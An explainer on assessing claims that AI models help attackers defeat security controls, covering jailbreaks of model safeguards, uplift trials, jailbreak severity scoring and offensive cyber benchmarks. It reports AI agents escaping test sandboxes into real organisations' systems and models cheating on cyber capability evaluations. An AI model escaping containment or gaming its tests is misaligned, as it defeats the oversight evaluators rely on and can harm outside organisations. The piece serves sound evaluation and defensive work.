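# How to evaluate claims that AI models can help defeat security controls when the evidence is unpublished

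## What does it mean for an AI model to help defeat security controls?

Security controls are measures that keep people from doing things on a computer system that they have no right to do. Examples include login checks, limits on what each account may do, patches for known flaws, and the separation of one network from another. Attackers look for ways past these controls, which used to require scarce skill, but AI models like those behind chatbots and coding assistants now do part of the work. Because these models read and write software well, they are also good at finding its flaws, and in 2026 the strongest of them began turning flaws into working attacks without human help.

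Officials, companies and researchers sometimes warn that a particular model can help attackers defeat security controls, but they often withhold the evidence. Publishing it might teach others the attack or reveal how an intelligence agency learned of it. Everyone else then has to judge the claim without the evidence. A sensible first step is to establish exactly what is being claimed, because "this model can bypass security" can describe very different events.

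Suppose an office building has doors that open to staff badges. A small computer checks each badge against a list, only the facilities manager may change the list, and the computer is on its own network. These are the building's security controls. Someone without a badge wants to get in and asks an AI model for help.

### Two meanings of "bypass"

If the model's help gets this person through the door, someone has bypassed a security control, and the building's owner has a problem.

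"Bypass" can also mean getting past a model's own safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it turns dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Suppose the would-be intruder rewords a question about badge readers and the model answers when it should have refused. That person has bypassed a safeguard but has not opened any doors.

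News reports treat these two events as one, although either can happen without the other. The jailbroken model may only repeat a page of the door maker's public manual. And a person can get real help against the doors without a jailbreak, either by using a model that has no safeguards or by wording the request as a facilities manager would when checking the building's own locks.

Two families of models from the US company Anthropic show the difference. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In Fable 5, classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifts those safeguards for Mythos 5's vetted users. The pairing continued in version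 5.1, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*. A jailbreak of Fable is therefore a worry because it might give users the abilities that Mythos users already have, while the worry with Mythos is who gets access.

A jailbreak matters to computer security only to the extent that it unlocks help against security controls that the person could not easily have got otherwise. Anthropic takes this view in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after the US government's June 2026 order against the model. That order followed a report of a bypassed safeguard. The company proposes to score any jailbreak partly on "capability gain", which is low if weaker models or other common tools can do the same thing. The score also reflects breadth, since a jailbreak may unlock one behaviour (narrow) or a whole class of them (universal).

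As a safety margin, Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests of that kind. A developer has an interest in judging breaches of its own product to be minor, but the test Anthropic proposes is the right one, and others can apply it.

A harmless jailbreak is still some evidence about the safeguard. If one rewording works, a more harmful one may exist, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. That is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a more harmful jailbreak.

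When a model's safeguards are weak, news of a jailbreak adds very little, and the model's usefulness to an attacker matters more. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The team, which works for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, also judged the model strong at building attacks on its own.

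### A ladder of claims

Warnings that AI models can help defeat security controls range from claims of a little help to claims of disaster. Three terms describe the steps in between. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that could let someone past a security control. A proof of concept is code that shows the vulnerability is real but isn't a usable attack. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control.

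| What the model does | In the office building | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explains known flaws | It summarises a public notice about a weakness in this make of door computer | The answer, set beside the notice |
| Finds a vulnerability | It points to a flaw in the door software | Confirmation from the maker or an independent expert that the flaw is real |
| Writes a proof of concept | Its code makes a spare door computer misbehave, though no door opens | A run on a test copy that others can repeat |
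| Writes a working exploit | Its code opens a door on a test bench | Repeated success against the product with its normal protections switched on |
| Completes an intrusion on a defended network | Starting from outside, it reaches the badge list and opens a door while staff watch for intruders | A record of the whole attempt, including the defences and any human help |
| Causes harm in the field | A thief enters a real office and equipment disappears | Proof that ties the loss to the attack, and the attack to the model |

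The steps are ordered by how much someone has to show. Real attacks can skip steps; for example, a thief with a stolen badge doesn't need an exploit.

The public evidence is already good for the lower steps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One AI system in the contest autonomously found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. The report also cites Big Sleep, a Google system that helped find a serious flaw in a widely used database engine.

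Models next became able to produce working exploits. Fasano and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders in April 2026.

In July 2026, an American and a British government testing body published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability". In the office building example, the model is told where the door software is weak and asked to exploit it. A high score is strong evidence that a model can write exploits, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would have found the weakness.

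An attacker with a working exploit still has much to do to complete an intrusion. On a real network, the attacker has to find the right machine, move from one machine to the next and recover from mistakes, and the defenders may notice. Anthropic says its Mythos-class models are strong at this longer work. But Bengio and colleagues caution that results from controlled settings give only limited insight into real attacks, partly because most tests examine isolated skills. For example, tests that let a model read a program's source code do not reliably predict how well it will do without that access.

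Human involvement also makes these claims harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that in November 2025, one AI developer found that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Whether it is fair to say "the AI broke in" depends on how hard those decisions were, and the percentage of effort doesn't measure that.

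Real-world harm is even harder to attribute to a model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but could not say whether AI had made attacks worse overall. Recorded attacks might rise because attackers have better tools, or because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

Warnings most often mislead by describing a higher step than the evidence supports. "AI can open office doors" is a poor description of a model that found a flaw nobody has managed to use. Much of the work on the lower steps is also ordinary defence. The maker of the door system, for example, would want that flaw found so it could fix it.

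### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. If a model's code opens a locked door in a bench test, the model has that capability, regardless of who is asking or what other tools exist.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. If a free program online can already defeat the same security control, the model provides almost no uplift. Uplift also depends on the actor's skill, so a model that makes a beginner competent may add little to what a professional attacker can do.

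Published definitions of "uplift" differ on what they compare a model's help with. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 counts help that people could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift as assistance beyond what the user already knows. Reading a door maker's public manual aloud to a beginner would be uplift under FedScoop's definition but not under Anthropic's. Readers of a warning about uplift therefore need to know which comparison it uses. The question is not settled at the official level either, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft open for comment until February 2027.

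Risk brings in the world outside the model: how many people try, how good the defences are, and what lies behind the door. A rough sum shows why uplift alone doesn't settle it. The number of extra break-ins is

extra break-ins = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative).

Suppose 1% of attempts on such doors succeed today, and the model raises that to 2%. With ten attempts a year, the model adds one break-in every ten years. With ten thousand attempts a year, it adds a hundred a year. The uplift per attempt is the same in both cases. If the model also makes attempts cheaper, there will probably be more of them, but this calculation omits that increase unless someone estimates it separately. A patch can reduce the risk to almost nothing without changing the model's capability on the test bench.

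So a warning that reports a capability has not yet reported an uplift, and a measured uplift is still some distance from a risk.

### The bodies that test models and issue warnings

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a wider change in the federal government, which has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports. Most documents about the events of 2026 use the older name, CAISI.

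According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means that a CAISI finding about what a model can do may not describe what a member of the public could get it to do.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests both what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Anthropic's launch announcement says that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during brief initial testing, and that a bounty programme for outside testers had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

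The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It has experience both carrying out attacks and defending against them, but can seldom publish what it knows.

### The states that evidence can be in

Evidence is published when anyone can read how the testers worked and what they found. In the office building example, the door maker would publish a notice describing the flaw, the test and the result. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is published in this sense, including the margins of error on its exploit scores.

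Companies often publish only part of the evidence. A door maker, for example, might announce that a flaw exists but not explain how to exploit it. Similarly, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that an outside partner had found the model's safeguards against harmful cyber requests the most robust of any it tested. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests, but it didn't name the partner or show the requests. Readers learn something from this, but they can't repeat the test.

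Evidence shared privately goes to a few people who can act on it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a door, for example, tells only its maker. Much official testing remains private in this way. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but NIST's public list of updates shows assessments of only a handful of models.

Only people with a security clearance may legally see classified evidence. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, so some results may never become public.

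Some warnings rest on word of mouth. For example, an official might tell a reporter, without sharing any documents, that a model can open office doors. The remark may be based on a thorough test or only on a rumour the official heard, and outsiders can't tell which from hearing it.

These states determine who can catch a mistake in a test, but they don't indicate its quality, since a classified test can be more careful than a published one. Who can catch a mistake may change over time, as when a researcher publishes the details of a flaw after the software maker has fixed it. The rules of a test can be secret as well as its results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Until it does, outsiders who hear that a model passed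 under that framework cannot know what the model had to do to pass.

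## What evidence would show that a model gives attackers material help?

Knowing what convincing evidence would look like helps readers decide how far to trust unpublished evidence. A claim that a model gives attackers material help is a claim about uplift, or how much more attackers can do with the model than without it, so it concerns people as well as software.

### A difference between two success rates

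For one kind of attacker and one kind of target,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative.

In the office building example, if beginners with a search engine and free tools get through one door in ten, and beginners who also have the model get through three in ten, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

That number applies only to those beginners and those doors. A professional who already opens nine doors in ten can gain at most ten percentage points, however good the model is. Uplift is zero on a door that everyone can already open. It is also zero on a door that nobody can open even with the model, but that is little reassurance, because a slightly better model might help someone open it.

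The answer also depends on how much time the beginners have. They might be able to open the door without the model in a month, but in a single afternoon only those with the model might manage it. In that case the model's contribution is speed, which matters a great deal if the building's owner replaces faulty door computers within a week, and hardly at all if the owner never replaces them.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Comparing it with no AI measures the total help AI provides, while comparing it with the AI models people can already get measures only what this model adds. Someone setting a budget for door security needs the total, but someone deciding whether to withhold one new model needs to know what it adds, because people would still have the other models. Trials vary on this as much as the published definitions do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*,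 Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Some gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software.

The help a model gives attackers beyond what existing models offer can shrink within months. According to the UK's AISI, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, does about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and access can't later be withdrawn. An attacker who lost access to Opus 4.6 that summer could therefore have switched to GLM-5.2 and lost little capability on narrow cyber tasks.

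A study that measures only what each new model adds to the last one can miss a large total increase. If five models in a row each add five points, every launch looks minor, but together they add 25 points. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A good study therefore reports both the increase over the previous model and the total increase.

### How a sound trial works

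Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups, because one person can't make a first attempt at the same security control under both conditions. If participants chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might all pick the model, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's help. In a small trial, researchers can also pair people with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which of each pair uses the model.

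The task should resemble a real attack, with participants pursuing a goal that a thief would have on a copy of the building's network with its usual protections running. A researcher working on a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that realism was one of the team's biggest worries, since nobody should care about uplift on an unrealistic task. No trial can test every way in, so a model that doesn't help people get in through the badge reader may still help them get in through the heating controls.

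All the groups get the same time and the same tools, apart from the model. Before anyone starts, the team publicly registers what will count as success, for example "the door opens within eight hours". A team that measures ten outcomes and chooses afterwards which one counts will often find uplift by chance.

Graders shouldn't know which participants had the model. Participants always know, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Paskov and colleagues report that blind grading only partly solves this problem. Graders need much less judgment to record whether a door opened than to assess a written report of "serious weaknesses".

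To measure what the new model adds, the trial needs another group that uses an older or openly available model. Adding this group makes the trial more expensive, and researchers tend to leave it out, as the published trials below show.

Testing AI also raises problems that a drug trial would not. People in the comparison group can open a chatbot on their phones, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Teams deal with this by handing out restricted laptops, or by offering an amnesty at the end to anyone who admits using one. Results can also change with practice, since a beginner who has never used a chatbot may gain little from it today but much more after six months of practice.

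The model may also change during a trial. One team noticed, while still designing its experiment, that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Researchers therefore have to use the same version throughout and report whether the safeguards were on. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary user can get. A trial can support a claim about a jailbreak only if the treatment group uses the jailbroken model.

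### A worked example

In an invented example, a team gives 80 beginners eight hours each to open a locked door. Of the 40 working without any model, 12 (30%) succeed. Of the 40 using the new model, 20 (50%) succeed, a gain of 20 percentage points.

With groups this small, luck could account for much of that. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.50 × 0.50/40) = 0.20 ± 0.21,

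or about −1 to 41 points. The result fits a model that does nothing, and it also fits one that more than doubles the success rate. If the model really did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine and psychology, recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, well below the customary 5%. By that standard the invented trial is a hint. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 31 points, and the result would pass easily.

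If a third group of 40 used an older model and 18 succeeded, or 45%, the new model would beat the old one by 5 points. The other 15 of the original 20 points would come from help that people could already get. A press office could truthfully announce either a 20-point gain or a 5-point gain.

The interval around those 5 points runs from about −17 to 27. The team would need about 765 people in each group for the interval to exclude zero at these success rates. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. Trials of that size can detect a large gain over having no AI, but they have almost no chance of detecting a small gain from one model to the next. A claim that a new model helps attackers slightly more than existing ones is therefore very hard to prove or refute this way.

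### What the human trials have found

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the main cyber trial for UK AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how novices and more technical participants were given three chains of tasks, each forming a complete attack. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial of penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition, which is weaker evidence because the teams were not randomly assigned.

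| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, from September 2025 to January 2026 | No AI | On the easiest chain, 18 points more novices and 5 points more technical participants finished with AI; the estimates were generally not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40, in 20 matched pairs, for eight hours each | No language model | 13 of 20 people with the model got results on the internal network, against 3 of 20 without |
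| Help Net Security | 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams | Human-only teams | About 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% |

The RAND trial is weak evidence that AI hardly helps attackers. Participants with AI used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with the safeguards on. Half of them had requests refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. AI helped novices mostly at the start of a chain, where it seems to have given them some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial was unlikely to find uplift there.

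RAND published that trial in May 2026, but models available in April had already overtaken its result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by the same team in June, describes giving the same challenges to AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands by itself. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, from instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. This wasn't a human trial, since the researchers gave the instructions themselves and had no comparison group. But people without AI had almost never finished the harder chains, so for these tasks it is strong evidence of large uplift over no AI.

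The challenges had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need people who can detect an attack and fight back. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect than the RAND trial did. Getting results on the internal network was 50 percentage points more common with the model. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants used a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, inside a coding agent. The team chose it partly because it rarely interrupts authorised testing with safety refusals. Better models, the use of agents instead of chatbots, and fewer refusals could each explain some of the difference from RAND's result, but we can't tell from these two trials how much each contributed.

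The study by Yu and colleagues also shows why the measure of success matters. They ran the same agent once on its own. It found 22 valid weaknesses and scored well above the average person without AI, but it never got into the internal network. The agent alone therefore looks about as good as a person with AI when judged by the number of weaknesses found, but much worse when judged by depth of access. Raw counts would also have favored the AI group, because expert graders rejected about a quarter of the 411 findings it reported, compared with about a fifth of the other group's 139. The highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

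Beginners may gain the most. Novices had the larger estimated gains in the RAND trial, and in the competition the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges fell from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. But this evidence is thin. Teams with AI may have differed from the others in skill or money, and ratios tend to fall as people get better even when the gain in percentage points stays the same. For example, a gain of 20 percentage points triples a 10% success rate but raises a 60% rate by only a third.

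This evidence has gaps that matter a great deal for the warnings of 2026. Neither randomised trial included a group using an older model, so both measured uplift over no AI. No published randomised trial appears to measure how much more a newer model helps with cyber attacks than an older one, to test Anthropic's Mythos models, or to include elite attackers, criminal gangs or state hacking groups. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and limits differ. Claims about how much a model helps a state hacking group therefore have to rest on other evidence, such as automated tests of the model, expert judgement or reports of real incidents.

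Unpublished trials may fill some of these gaps. Researchers discussed 16 studies with Paskov and colleagues and, for commercial or security reasons, did not expect to publish three of them.

### A design to borrow from chemical and biological testing

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used a more elaborate design to study a different danger. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used the model from the start, another used only internet search, and a third used internet search on the first day and then revised its plans with the model on the second. This design separates the model's help in making a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without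 knowing which had involved the model.

The team decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it passed a statistical test adjusted for the number of comparisons, equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The 5-point gain in the worked example would fail on size alone, while the 20-point gain is big enough but would fail the statistical test.

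Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift, but experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% of the sample in biology to 69% in chemistry. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without helping people measurably more than a search engine does. This matters for cyber warnings because outsiders often hear about nothing more than a demonstration of expert-looking code.

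Cyber researchers could adopt most of this design. They could define the attacker by a minimum and maximum skill level, set the thresholds beforehand, and test separately whether the model helps a beginner start from nothing and whether it helps someone repair an attack that partly works. But no group came back for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from another day's work. A cyber version should include such a group.

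Other parts of the framework don't carry over to cyberattacks. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test plans for chemical attacks by carrying them out, so they had to rely on experts' estimates of whether each plan would work. In a cyber study, people can try the attack on a simulated network while the team observes the result. The framework also requires a scenario with at least 100 casualties and uses the record of past attempts to measure reliability, and neither has an obvious equivalent for break-ins. Internet search was a reasonable baseline for measuring total uplift, but a decision about one new cyber model also requires a comparison with the older-model group.

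### Do the jailbreak severity criteria measure help?

A developer who hears of a new jailbreak has to act within days, which is too soon for a trial that takes months. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is meant for that situation. Its four criteria are the capability gain and breadth described earlier, ease of weaponization (how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack), and discoverability (how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique).

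After Fable 5 became publicly available again in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale built on these criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the four criteria and add up the scores. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other features. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

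Capability gain is very close to uplift as defined above. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft also gives a lower score if the model's output mixes good answers with bad ones and only an expert could tell them apart. That seems right, given how many findings the graders rejected in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

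Assessors judge the criterion against a rubric rather than counting how many people succeed, so it still doesn't measure uplift. It also gives most weight to help for experts, with the highest scores going to output that matches a domain expert's work or significantly speeds an expert up. A jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into passable intruders might score lower, even though beginners far outnumber experts and there is tentative evidence from the RAND trial that they gain the most.

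The other three criteria describe how far and how fast the help could spread. They help in deciding how quickly to respond, but they are closer to measures of risk than of uplift. Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can reach a higher level by being broad, easy and public. To judge uplift, readers need the capability-gain score on its own and the list of tools and models it was measured against. That comparison was central to the dispute over Fable 5.

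### What incident reports can and can't show

Incident reports describe real attackers and victims, whereas trials use volunteers on practice networks. Bengio and colleagues reported good evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI models, some of it from AI companies' own security analyses.

Finding a chatbot in a criminal's records is weak evidence that the attack depended on it, because nearly everyone in the field now uses AI. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, almost all of them apparently in mainland China, and 95% had used AI tools for it in the past year. For analysing vulnerabilities, 93% used AI in at least a quarter of cases, but only 44% thought it could do the job alone or with a little checking. If honest testers use AI this routinely, criminals probably do too.

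An incident report is evidence of material help when it shows what would have happened without the model. For example, the same group may have tried the same kind of target before and failed, or logs may show that the attacker was stuck at one step for days until the model solved it, at a time when no other tool could have. AI companies can rarely show this. They can see what a customer asked their own model, but not which other tools the customer was using or what the customer would have done without the model.

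Changes in access to a model could provide evidence of whether it materially helps attackers. When a company closes an attacker's account, investigators can check whether the attack stalls or continues with another model. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staged product launches as natural experiments, because some places get a model earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their users. This would be harder with attackers, who can hide their location. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity, though even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the attacks would have happened without AI.

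Incidents can settle some questions that trials can't. A single well-documented intrusion in which a model carried out most of the attack on a defended network would prove that this is possible, whatever a trial with volunteers had found. It would not show how often attackers succeed with the model when they would have failed without it.

### What a claimant must show

The guidelines for randomised trials include a test that works for almost any claim of uplift, which is whether the claim can be stated in one sentence that names the people, task, model, comparison, effect size and period. A claim that can't be stated this way usually goes beyond its evidence. For the worked example, the sentence would be "Among beginners attacking this door system for eight hours in autumn 2026, access to the new model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 41) compared with free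 tools and a search engine."

None of this requires anyone to publish an attack. A claimant who has only a demonstration or an incident can answer some of the points below and should say which ones remain blank. At a minimum, a claimant should state:

- who the attackers were, and how skilled they were at hacking and at using AI
- what they attacked, and which defences were running
- which version of the model they used, on what dates, and whether its safeguards were on, off or jailbroken
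- what the comparison group had, including the best model that anyone could already get
- what counted as success, how long people had, and whether the team fixed both beforehand
- how many people succeeded in each group, out of how many, with an interval around the difference
- who judged the results, and whether they knew which group had the model

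## How is offensive cyber capability tested?

Most evidence about what models can do against security controls comes from automated tests, because trials with human participants are slow. In an automated test, a program gives the model a task, lets it work alone and checks the result. These tests involve no people, so they measure capability and not uplift, but testers can repeat them on every new model.

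### One test from start to finish

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The paper *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the set in enough detail to follow one task from start to finish.

The model receives the source code of a real program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. It must then run its own code on the target without permission. In the office building example, the testers hand over the door software, show that a certain badge makes the door computer crash, and ask the model to open the door. They withhold the maker's patch to keep the task realistic.

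The attack takes place in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where it should do no harm. The target runs as a separate machine inside the sandbox, and the model can reset the target if an attempt breaks it. The sandbox can fail to contain the attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews an OpenAI test that in July 2026 reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also covers three incidents in which Anthropic's models got from a practice environment to real organisations' systems. Siddik recommends that testers try every route out of the sandbox before a run and keep network logs during it.

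Wang and colleagues ran the models as agents, mostly inside the developers' own coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The choice of tools is part of elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do.

The computing budget is another part of elicitation. ExploitGym limits each attempt to two hours. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average attempt took 70 minutes and cost about $35. Other testers limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

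To check the result, the testers hide a newly generated string where only someone who has broken in can read it. If the model submits the right string, it got in. But it may have used a different, easier flaw or copied a published exploit, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw.

The UK's AISI also has people review these records, which can be very long. Its free tool, Transect, helps reviewers find the parts worth reading closely and check their interpretation against the record. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is why this review is necessary.

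### Six kinds of test

Testers can change the model's starting information, its target or its goal. Each change affects which step on the ladder of claims a good score supports. The table lists the kinds of test from least to most realistic.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Usual score | Claim a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A question about security | An answer that matches the key | Percentage right | Explains known flaws |
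| Capture-the-flag tasks | A small practice target with a weakness built in | The hidden string | Success rate at each level of difficulty | Finds and exploits flaws, but only in exercises |
| Known vulnerabilities in real software | Code that contains a known flaw, often with a description | An input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the patched one | Share of flaws triggered | Writes a proof of concept; also finds a vulnerability, if there was no description |
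| Exploit development | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Unauthorised access by way of that flaw | Number of working exploits | Writes a working exploit, if the normal protections were on |
| Cyber range | A starting point on a simulated network, and a goal | Reaching the goal | Complete runs, or average steps completed | Completes an intrusion against the defences that the range includes |
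| Live software | A current product with no planted flaw | A new flaw that the maker or an expert confirms, or a set objective | Confirmed flaws, or share of objectives met | Finds vulnerabilities or writes exploits in products people use |

None of these tests supports the top step of the ladder, harm in the field.

Evaluators have mostly stopped using knowledge questions to test the strongest models. These questions are easy to run because a program can ask a model hundreds of them and grade the answers. But a model that can describe a vulnerability may be unable to exploit it, and once a model can exploit vulnerabilities, its score on knowledge questions adds very little information about its offensive capability.

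Capture-the-flag tasks were the main measure until this year. AISI sorts its own into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice-level tasks as typically needing less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks as needing ten years or more. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each task tests a skill in isolation, and its format makes clear that there is something to find.

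In tests on known vulnerabilities, the score depends heavily on how much the testers tell the model. Siddik cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious vulnerabilities when it had their public descriptions, and 7% when it didn't. CyberGym, the largest collection of this kind that Wang and colleagues list, has 1,507 tasks.

Exploit development is harder. ExploitGym's tasks come from 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Wang and colleagues published these results in May 2026:

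| Model | Exploits, of 898 | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6. But the main results come from targets with their standard defences switched off. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. The 157 exploits show that the model could turn many real flaws into attacks in a test environment. Only the smaller number that worked with the defences on would support a claim about products as people run them. The models' own safeguards were also switched off.

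A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. ExploitBench, used in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, has reached that point. It covers 20 serious flaws in Chrome's engine, according to *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity?*, a post by MindFort, which sells AI security testing. Goryachev reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on it, up from the previous model's 78.5%. ExploitBench can still show how far a weaker model trails, but not whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

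### Full attacks on a cyber range

On a cyber range, a model has to combine all these skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also measures the average number of steps completed, which shows progress even among models that never finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

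AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones.

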